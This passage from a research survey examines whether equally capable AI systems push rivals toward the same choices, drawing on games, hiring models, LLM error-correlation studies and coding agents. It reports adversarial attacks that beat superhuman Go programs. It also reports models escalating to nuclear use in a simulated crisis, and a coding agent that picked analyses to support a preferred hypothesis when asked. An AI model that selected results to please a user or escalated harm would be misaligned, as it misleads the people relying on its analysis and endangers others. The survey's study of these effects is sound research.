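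Draws are also more common among better players. *Fairer Chess* (2021) gives draw rates of 35% for non-elite players and 58% for elite players, and reports that the strongest programs draw most of their games against each other. This fits the spinning-top model, in which strategies become less varied as skill rises. But a draw doesn't show that the two players used similar strategies. Games with completely different openings can end in draws, and so can games in which one player attacks throughout and the other defends.

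### Shared engines and chess openings

Data on openings are a better test of whether players' strategies have converged. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped players on an online chess platform by how much AI feedback they had received on their games. Groups with more feedback used less diverse openings (correlation −0.59). People who ask for more feedback may also differ in other ways, so the researchers used changes to the platform's feedback feature as natural experiments to test whether AI was the cause.

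Chess players had partly settled on common openings long before superhuman AI. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) found that the popularity of different first moves fluctuated between 1900 and 1960 and then became more stable. Over a longer period, though, openings became more varied. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compared five centuries of recorded games with the training of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. People at first overwhelmingly preferred to move the king's pawn two squares and gradually found other good moves, while AlphaZero started by treating all first moves equally and gradually discarded most of them.

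According to Beheim, by the end of its training AlphaZero preferred many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions. This is evidence for the first premise of the homogenisation argument, that capable players independently find the same answers. But people and AlphaZero found several good first moves, and all of them remained viable.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed chess experts, 60% of whom agreed that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles less diverse. All the experts thought surprise and variability still mattered when people play each other.

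Surprise matters because people have limited memories. Elite players sometimes choose a sideline, an opening that engines rate slightly below the best, in the hope that the opponent has not prepared for it. Suppose a sideline costs a player 0.02 points on average against a prepared opponent and gains 0.10 points against an unprepared one. If *q* is the chance that the opponent is unprepared, it is worth playing when

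0.10*q* > 0.02(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be more than one in six. As the sideline becomes popular, more opponents prepare for it, and eventually it stops being worthwhile. Players then need another one. This is the same advantage of rarity that protects purple orchids among yellow ones.

The advantage would disappear if both players could consult Stockfish during the game, because neither would be unprepared. Companies can consult AI while they compete, so they may find it harder to surprise one another with an inferior plan. They could still gain from surprise by acting before a rival has time to build a factory or hire staff.

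Organisers have also changed the game. Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that some elite events introduced special formats to discourage draws. Freestyle chess, also called Chess960, starts each game from one of 960 arrangements of the pieces on the back row, which makes most memorised openings useless. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen helped launch a professional tour for it in 2025. These changes preserved variety by giving players new problems, because competition under the old rules was not producing enough of them. A regulator might change the rules of a market in a similar way, though usually for other reasons.

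### Bluffing in poker

Unlike chess, poker has hidden cards, which give even a perfect player a reason to be unpredictable. Kuhn poker is a version small enough to work out by hand, with a deck of only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card. The first player may then bet another chip, and the second must match it or give up the pot.

Suppose the second player has the queen. A bet from the first player means that she has either the king or the jack, since a good player doesn't bet with the queen here. If the second player matches the bet, he gains 3 chips if she is bluffing with the jack and loses 1 if she has the king. Let *b* be the proportion of her bets that are bluffs. He has nothing to gain by changing his reply when

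3*b* = 1 − *b*

so *b* is one quarter. The two cards are equally likely, so she should bet with the jack a third as often as with the king.

This fixes only the ratio, so she can bluff with the jack anywhere from never to a third of the time and do equally well, provided she adjusts the rest of her play to match. Two perfect players can therefore have different strategies, and one perfect player will often play the same card differently from one hand to the next. In Czarnecki and colleagues' analysis, Kuhn poker seemed to have the same shape as Blotto, with no narrowing at the top.

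Many professional poker players now study with solvers, programs that calculate approximate equilibrium strategies. Players who learned the same solution perfectly would have the same strategy but often make different moves, because the strategy chooses some moves at random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Players would also have good reasons to depart from the equilibrium strategy. In Kuhn poker, that strategy has a player holding the queen match a bet a third of the time, but against someone who never bluffs, the player should always fold. Two people who trained with the same solver might therefore play quite differently if one usually faced cautious opponents and the other faced reckless ones.

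### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

Go programs play far better than people but can still lose to programs trained solely to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such adversaries against KataGo. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games, even when KataGo was using enough computing power to be superhuman.

The adversaries didn't play Go well. In their best-known trick, the cyclic attack, they lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around some of theirs, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses the whole ring at once.

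Amateurs easily beat these adversaries, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. This creates a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. If these were the only players, Nash clustering would put all three in the same cluster. The cycle means that KataGo was further from perfect play than its results against people had suggested. It doesn't refute the spinning-top hypothesis, because a perfect player would not fall for the adversary's trick.

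The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Programs from different developers therefore shared a weakness as well as a high level of skill. This could give rivals a reason to use different systems, because a company that found a flaw in its own AI system could guess that a competitor's similar system had the same flaw, but would have a harder time guessing the flaws of an unusual one.

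Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained even after KataGo had trained against their attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences: training programs on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training the defender to resist them, and using a different neural network design. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

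This is some of the best evidence that solutions create new problems, since adversaries found another successful attack against each repaired program. It also suggests a limit to how new those problems are, because most of the reliable attacks were variations on the cyclic attack.

The attackers also had the unusual advantage of practising against an opponent that stayed the same until they had learned to beat it. A company usually can't play thousands of trial games against a rival, and the rival may change its strategy in the meantime. But if companies sell their AI systems to the public, competitors can buy access and test them as often as they like.

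People may also be able to challenge these programs in more ordinary ways. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo became the first human to win a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. How close this puts him to the program's level depends on the match terms, such as time limits and any head start he received.

How much remains to be discovered in a game depends heavily on its size. A project that publishes KataGo opening books for small Go boards says that its 7-by-7 analysis may be close to optimal, which would leave equally capable players little to find there. The 9-by-9 board is much harder. An update in February 2026 made its books about 70% larger and revised the value of many side variations. The full 19-by-19 board has more than four times as many points as the 9-by-9 board.

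## Whether AI models make the same choices: theory and experiments, 2021 to 2026

Superhuman Go programs from different developers share a weakness. The AI models that companies use for hiring or planning may also share weaknesses, so rivals that buy from different suppliers could still make the same choices and mistakes. Computer scientists worked out why this might be harmful, and several years later they measured how similar the models are.

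### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modeled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate available.

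Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time and last the other 50%. The algorithm ranks the same candidate first 70% of the time and last the other 30%.

If both firms rely on recruiters, the one that hires first has a 50% chance of getting the outstanding candidate. The second has a 25% chance, because it also needs the first firm to have missed that candidate. Neither firm knows which will hire first, so each has a 37.5% chance overall. If both use the algorithm, the first firm's chance rises to 70%, but the second firm has no chance, because the outstanding candidate either has already been hired or is at the bottom of the same list. Each firm's overall chance is 35%.

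| A firm's chance of getting the outstanding candidate | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if it had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because of how drivers respond to it.

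The algorithm does harm in this example only if it is right between 67% and 75% of the time. Above 75%, its accuracy makes up for the lost second opinion. Below 67%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiters, so the two firms choose different methods. Similarly, in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models, the firms could settle on different methods when the algorithm was only slightly better than people.

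They proved that the paradox can arise whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others don't. In one of these others, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by sharing.

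The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with three candidates in which the firms together lose about 4%. In another of their examples, with four candidates and three firms, each firm loses about 0.2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture in such a market doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

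The first condition matters most for rivals with equally capable AI. When it holds, the firm that hires second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate one shared with its rival. Such firms would want AI tools that make different mistakes from their rivals' tools, if these are available.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Two good models will often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement on multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random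 choices.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were of similar size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. When one Google model and one model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

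Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on about 81% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy gave the same answer to 90% of the questions, their similarity would be (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. The full measure also accounts for how likely each model is to give each answer.

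Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

The first premise of the homogenisation argument is that equally capable tools find the same best answer. These results suggest that capable models also tend to give the same wrong answers. However, some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may choose those for good reasons. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so they could share fewer errors in total even if a larger proportion of their errors are shared.

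Kim and colleagues then used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate a labour market. In one test, 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job.

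In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person. Among the markets that used AI, firms hired the worst staff when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the best staff when they used the newest models from several companies, even though those models' rankings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Accuracy therefore mattered more than variety in that comparison. The people who got jobs were happiest with their employers when every firm used the same model, because a candidate it ranked highly could choose among many offers.

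### Questions with many good answers

Choosing a company's strategy is seldom like answering a multiple-choice question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared the responses with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how close two lists are, with 1 meaning that they match.

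For 79% of the requests, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river.

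Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that such scores are hard to interpret. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary. They found that the typical similarity of such responses was about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A score of 0.8 is therefore less remarkable than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests, which Jiang and colleagues offer only as a guide to the scale.

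Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs of responses to the same request scored that high. So some of the convergence is real, but the raw scores overstate it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80% of the responses used a river, compared with 90% in a set of older responses shared by Jiang and colleagues. The rest used many different images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

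Neither team compared the models with people, who have described time as a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

A company can get less predictable answers by changing its request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. If rivals all ask their models to be original, they may all switch from the most popular idea to the next most popular one.

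### An experiment on matching and differing

Rivals often have an incentive to match each other or to differ, but the metaphor test offered neither. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues compared how models and people respond to such incentives. They distinguish primary monoculture, the tendency to give the same answers without any reason to match, from strategic monoculture, in which models become more or less alike because they have an incentive to.

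Researchers asked 301 people in the United States and 16 models from seven developers to complete 12 tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. The experiment had three treatments.

- **Picking:** any valid answer would do.
- **Coordination:** two participants earned a reward only if they gave the same answer.
- **Divergence:** two participants earned a reward only if they gave different answers.

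Each person took part in one treatment and could win a dollar. The models' instructions in the last two treatments mentioned a reward but offered no money. Each model answered each request 50 times in every treatment, which makes 3 × 16 × 12 × 50 = 28,800 responses.

The agreement rate is the probability that two independent participants give the same answer. For example, if half of a group says "blue" and half says "red", the rate is 50%. The table shows the averages across the 12 requests.

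| | Two people | Two copies of the same model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models had much more primary monoculture than people, meaning that their baseline choices were more alike. Their choices also became more similar when they were rewarded for matching and less similar when they were rewarded for differing, so some of their similarity was strategic. They were better than people at matching but worse at differing.

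The models sometimes matched by changing their answer. When asked for a positive number without having to match, they answered 7 or 42 in 70% of cases and 1 in only 6%. When they had to match, 79% of their answers were 1, which stands out as the first positive number. People also looked for answers that stood out. When asked to match on a month, 36% of people said November, the month of the experiment, while about half of the models' answers were January.

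Unlike the others, the instructions for picking didn't tell the models to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. The 58% figure therefore partly reflects hasty answers, but 45% is still about three times the human rate.

The last column of the table is the most relevant to rivals that use equally capable but different models. In the divergence treatment, which rewarded different answers, two such models gave different answers 92% of the time, close to the 96% for people. Two copies of one model did so only 73% of the time, so most of the models' disadvantage in this treatment came from being paired with a copy.

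Real rivals would often find it harder to differ than they would when naming cities, where there are thousands of options and no penalty for choosing an obscure one. In the game with two markets, even firms that randomised perfectly usually ended up in the same market.

### How much the models vary

Individual models varied widely around these averages. When it should have differed from its copy, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time, and its behaviour hardly changed between treatments. DeepSeek-R1 matched its copy only 11% of the time when it should have differed. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, matched their copies less often when matching was rewarded than when it didn't matter.

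Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at both matching its copy and differing from it. Its copies agreed 61% of the time in the picking treatment, 85% when they needed to match and 12% when they needed to differ. A small DeepSeek model also agreed with its copy only 12% of the time when they needed to differ, but it was the worst of the 16 models at matching, with 40%. It may have differed mainly because its answers were erratic.

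Some of the models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the divergence treatment, copies of these reasoning models agreed 17% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the other models. This might mean newer models are better at choosing differently from their copies, since developers have continued to improve reasoning. But all 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show how well the far more capable models of late 2026 would do.

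### Why copies fail to keep apart

The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually understood the task. In the divergence treatment, they most often wrote about choosing something obscure. But a copy that reasons the same way may choose the same obscure thing, which is also the problem facing the fugitive at the three bridges.

The solution in both cases is to randomise. A player who picks one of *n* answers with equal probability will differ from any opponent with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, whatever the opponent does. For letters of the alphabet, this is 25/26, or about 96%. Two copies of a program with no randomness will always give the same answer if they have the same instructions, so they will always match, even when the goal is to differ.

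Ballestero and colleagues tested whether the models could randomise. They asked 14 models to list 100 valid answers, or every valid answer when the category was letters or months, and then to choose one at random. The models easily produced long lists, so they had many answers to choose from. Copies that chose this way agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the divergence treatment. Perfectly random choices from identical lists would have agreed only about 2% of the time.

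If only one copy used this method while the other played as usual, they agreed 4% of the time. Using different procedures therefore prevented more matching choices than sharing the same imperfectly random one. Two firms with the same model could benefit from this without communicating if they happened to instruct it differently.

A simpler way to add randomness is to raise a model's temperature setting, which makes it more likely to choose less probable words. At the highest settings, the copies agreed less in all three treatments, which made them better at differing but worse at matching. The lowest settings had the opposite effects. Even at these extremes, people were still better at differing and the models at matching.

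The researchers also gave the models personas based on 50 of the human participants, including their age, job and education. With these personas, copies of the same model behaved more like people, but still agreed more often than people did when they were supposed to differ. Across all pairs of models, the personas made matching harder without making it easier to differ. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself changed its written reasoning more than its results, reducing agreement in the divergence treatment by only two percentage points.

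### What it costs to hire the same way

Ballestero and colleagues give a hiring example that can be solved exactly. Half the applicants are highly productive and half are not. Two firms each have room for a quarter of the applicants. Their AI agents can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative but contain independent errors. Each agent gives an applicant a score of 1 if productive or 0 if not, plus a random error drawn from the standard bell curve.

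If both agents read CVs, both firms get the same score for each applicant. Together they need half of the applicants, so they make offers to everyone who scores above 0.5. Based on the bell curve, 69% of those people are productive.

If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, the firms make offers to partly different people. Each firm can then fill its jobs by making offers to about the top 31% of its own list, instead of the top 50%. Someone with a bad CV but excellent letters still has a chance. The share of productive workers in each firm rises to 73%.

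Neither agent is better informed than before, so the whole gain comes from the difference between them. The firms get this gain only if they end up with different sources. If both agents independently decide that CVs are the natural place to start, the firms lose the gain, even though each choice was reasonable. A firm can avoid this by using information its rival doesn't have, such as its own interviews.

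### Models that compete in different ways

In the experiments so far, models gave single answers. In a longer contest, a player can respond to its opponent's moves, so models have more chances to show different strategies.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

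In a single round, defecting always pays more. In a repeated game it may not, because an opponent can retaliate. Suppose your opponent will cooperate until you defect and then defect forever, and the game ends after each round with probability *p*. If you always cooperate, you expect 3/*p* points. If you defect from the start, you expect 5 points in the first round and (1 − *p*)/*p* points after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

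3/*p* ≥ 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*

which is true when *p* is 50% or less. But if your opponent always defects, your best reply is always to defect too. Two equally able players could therefore settle on either cooperation or conflict without making a mistake.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, with *p* mostly at 10% or 25% and once at 75%. They entered models alongside well-known strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions in total.

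The models had persistently different styles. Google's Gemini models exploited opponents that cooperated and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this hurt them badly, and in one tournament Gemini helped drive them to extinction. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the most willing to resume cooperation after a betrayal. It cooperated even more than OpenAI's model but beat it head to head.

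All the models got the same prompts, so the differences came from the models and their settings. The researchers chose models with similar places in their developers' product ranges, but that doesn't make them equally capable. They ran each tournament only once. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that good models all find the same way to play.

Payne (2026) then replaced games played for points with simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and simultaneously chose a public signal, which could be a bluff, and a private action. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

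Claude won all six of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It was comparatively passive in open-ended crises but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a fixed date.

These are very few games, and Payne didn't match the models for ability. But Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If one model had just been better than the other, a deadline shouldn't have reversed their results. The reversal suggests that the models had different strengths and that the situation determined which strengths mattered.

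None of the models ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Several powers advised by different models might therefore escalate in different ways but all overlook accommodation and withdrawal.

Equally good results can also hide different behavior. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with several leading models in bargaining games. The two groups made similar total gains from trade, but the models proposed cautious, generous deals that other models usually accepted. People proposed deals that fit ideas of fairness, and other players rejected these more often.

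### The people who write the instructions

In most of these experiments, researchers gave every model the same instructions, but real users have their own goals and ways of expressing them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that negotiated on their behalf as buyers and sellers, then compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting.

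Imas reports that the results of negotiations between agents varied at least as much as those between people, contrary to predictions that they would be more uniform. *Agentic Interactions* finds that users' gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about their users' characteristics. These traits must have affected the agents through what the users wrote. The effects were sometimes the reverse of those in negotiations between people.

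Users also differed in what the researchers call machine fluency, the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what the user wants. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) reports that the researchers see these differences as a possible new source of inequality. Two rivals with equally capable AI might therefore get unequal results because one gives better instructions.

A wide range of outcomes doesn't prove that the agents used a wide range of strategies. Two agents could follow the same bargaining method from different opening offers and reach quite different prices. The same method could also produce different results because one user is in a hurry and the other isn't.

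Ballestero and colleagues note that buyers and sellers have different roles and conflicting interests, whereas the participants in their own experiment were in identical positions. Rival supermarkets resemble those participants if they ask for general advice about how to compete, but they are more like the buyers and sellers if each gives its AI a different budget, private sales figures and a clear idea of which customers it wants.

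## What firms and researchers do with shared AI, 2024 to 2026

A supermarket chain can give its AI adviser private sales figures that its rivals can't buy. Since 2024, management scholars have argued about whether resources like these can keep a company ahead when everyone has good AI.

### Whether AI that anyone can buy gives an advantage

In 2024, Barney and Martin Reeves, chairman of the BCG Henderson Institute, compared generative AI with the steam engine, the electric motor and the personal computer. These technologies created enormous value but seldom gave their users a lasting advantage, because nearly every company had to adopt them. Barney and Reeves expected the same of AI, apart from some short-term gains for early users. They made an exception for companies that already have an advantage rivals can't reproduce with AI, since AI may make that advantage more profitable. For example,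 a chain that owns the best sites in a city could use AI to stock each shop better, and rivals with the same software would still have worse sites.

The University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* argues that any advantage will come from how a company uses AI, not whether it does. In a later article quoted by Executive Magazine, Barney and two co-authors predicted that AI "will be a source of homogenization".

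In *关于人工智能与企业竞争优势的三个基本判断* ("Three Basic Judgements about AI and Competitive Advantage"), Ma Hao and colleagues (2026) objected that Barney treats AI as if it were electricity, which is the same whether it comes from wind or a dam. They think AI is more like business software, which suppliers sell in different versions and companies adopt at different times, for different jobs and with different staff.

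They argue that a company can gain a lasting advantage from its own data, from algorithms trained on those data, and from the skill its people and machines develop by learning together. None of these is generally for sale. They add that even a technology that is the same for everyone can have lasting effects on whoever gets it first. For example, a village that got electricity early could improve its school and roads, and might stay ahead of its neighbours for years after they were connected too.

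This reply is based on argument rather than data. It is closer to Barney's position than it sounds, because both sides think that how a company uses AI matters. Much of the dispute is about what counts as AI. Barney usually means the product on sale, while Ma and colleagues also include everything a company has built around it.

Ma and colleagues concede that Barney would be right about companies run entirely by AI agents. People's moods and cultures make companies hard to combine, but one automated company could easily buy another and connect the two. The researchers imagine these purchases continuing until a single owner has every advantage and no competitors, just as connecting every village's wires creates a national grid.

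Equally able companies might not end up like this, since each could refuse to sell, and a competition authority might block the purchases. The companies might also stay different if their owners still wrote the agents' instructions. In the negotiation experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, agents' results depended on who had instructed them.

Some evidence suggests that companies benefit unequally from the same product. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, links adoption to a company's size and its past investment in intangible assets, which include software and know-how. It concludes that AI could widen productivity gaps even when every company can buy the same models. The data cover only the use of one product, not the companies' performance. Two companies can also follow the same strategy and have very different productivity.

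### What chatbots advise companies to do

When companies ask chatbots for general advice, the answers don't draw on the companies' private data. Romasanta and colleagues found that chatbots then lean the same way on common business dilemmas. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that they ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each simulation, a model had to choose between two solutions, such as using technology to replace workers or to help them.

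The models often kept the same preference when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of one.

The researchers blame the text that models learn from, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. This is plausible, but uniform advice isn't always bad. If nine in ten of the companies would do better by helping their workers than by replacing them, a good adviser would give those nine the same advice, but it would be wrong for the tenth.

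The software developer Cody Collier found even stronger agreement on everyday questions. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, reports that Collier collected 127,918 answers from 65 models made by 30 companies. Asked which book would change the user's life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Asked what to study, they chose computer science 90% of the time. When they named a place to put $10,000, they chose an index fund 98% of the time.

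How much this matters depends on the question. An index fund is hardly a worse choice because a neighbour has one too, as in the river crossing without a pursuer. But a degree can become a worse choice when many people pick it, because graduates compete for the same jobs, as in the El Farol problem.

Collier also told the models to avoid the obvious answer, but they mostly moved to the same second answer. This could be worse than agreeing on the obvious one. In the game with markets worth 6 and 4, two firms get 3 each if both enter the larger market, but 2 each if both choose the smaller one to avoid the obvious choice.

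Details about the user's situation that nobody else would supply did make the answers differ, and so did a random number to choose with. Choosing at random works well when all the options are good, but a company whose options differ greatly in value would do better to supply the details.

Collier ran his test alone, but an independent recount of his data found the same pattern, with slightly different figures. He used the models without standing instructions or any memory of the user, so people whose chatbots remember them may get more varied answers.

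### Programmers who share an assistant

People don't have to follow the advice they get, so similar answers need not lead to similar behavior. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Gordon Burtch of Boston University examined 61,565 programs that 28,926 people submitted to 285 Kaggle programming contests held between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, which makes their solutions easy to compare.

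Burtch used two measures of code similarity. The first compares the words and word pairs in the code, giving more weight to rare ones. The second uses a model trained to find code that does a similar job. To check that they measure different things, he created programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables. The first measure grouped the programs by naming style, and the second grouped them by method.

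After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average distance in wording between two programs in the same contest fell by 0.0017 a month from about 0.78, which adds up to a drop of roughly 9% by mid-2026. The second measure, which compares the programs' approach, showed no significant change.

People who had competed before ChatGPT also came to write more similar code, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain the result. The convergence was greatest in routine parts of the code, such as variable names and the commands that load data or draw charts. It did not extend to the commands that call machine-learning algorithms, which are central to how a program solves the problem.

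Burtch suggests that contestants choose the method themselves and leave the routine parts to AI. Similarly, if a manager chooses an unusual market and lets a chatbot write the brochure, only the brochure would be standard. If the manager also asks the chatbot which market to enter, that choice may become standard too. Burtch expects people to delegate such decisions when they think the model knows better, which will probably happen more often as models improve.

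The finding about approach is also less certain than the one about wording. The 95% confidence interval for the monthly change in approach runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so it includes a fall as large as the one in wording. But Burtch also measured how many independent ways the programs in a contest differed. That number fell for wording but not for approach, and the confidence interval for approach rules out a fall comparable to the one in wording.

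In programming contests where the share of AI use was ten percentage points higher, the average distance between programs was 0.017 lower in wording and 0.009 lower in approach. Heavy use of AI may therefore narrow the range of approaches a little.

Burtch left out near-duplicates and programs that contestants had openly copied from one another, which makes sense for isolating the effect of AI assistants. But if the homogenisation argument is right, rivals will copy whoever is ahead, and we can't tell from his results whether such copying has increased.

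Similar code may also be less reliable on new data. Kaggle contestants can see how well their programs do on public data, but the final ranking uses hidden data. In contests where the programs were more alike, scores fell further on the hidden data. This is only a correlation, but a shared blind spot could explain it.

### Analysts who share an agent

A Kaggle contestant can choose a method and have AI write the code. Researchers have also tested what happens when AI agents choose the methods themselves.

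Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of social scientists had already studied this question. All the teams had the same data, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts.

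Anyone analysing these data has to decide which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical method to use. Alizadeh and colleagues tracked 174 possible decisions of this kind. They measured the overlap between two analyses by dividing the number of decisions found in both by the number found in at least one. For example, if two analyses each contain ten decisions and share seven, their overlap is 7/13, or 0.54.

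| | People | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of analyses per team or attempt | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Median overlap between two analyses in the group | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Conclusions that immigration reduces support | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The first two figures for people come from a random sample of 20 teams.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex used methods as diverse as people's and that Claude Code's were more diverse. That holds for the number of analyses, but the overlaps show that Codex's analyses were much more alike than people's. In 95% of its attempts, Codex used ordinary least squares, a basic statistical method.

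Claude Code made less conventional choices, and its main analysis often combined two measures of immigration that the human teams always kept separate. But half of its attempts used the same set of 13 countries, compared with a quarter of the human teams. The two agents' analyses also overlapped more with each other (0.55) than with the human teams' analyses (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex), even though rival companies built the agents.

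Despite these differences in method, the three groups mostly reached the same conclusion. Rival companies might likewise study a market in different ways and still all decide to enter it.

The researchers then told the agents to look for defensible analyses and select the results that best supported the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported it in 18 of 20 attempts, up from two, although its estimates had hardly changed. Codex's count rose from three to five. If managers make clear which plan they prefer, some agents may find reasons for it. Rivals' strategies would then stay different if their managers had different hunches, but their AI's advice would be worth little.

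A study of financial markets found much less variety. In an earlier project, 164 human teams had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. One hypothesis was that the market's efficiency had not changed over time. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the human teams and compared the results.

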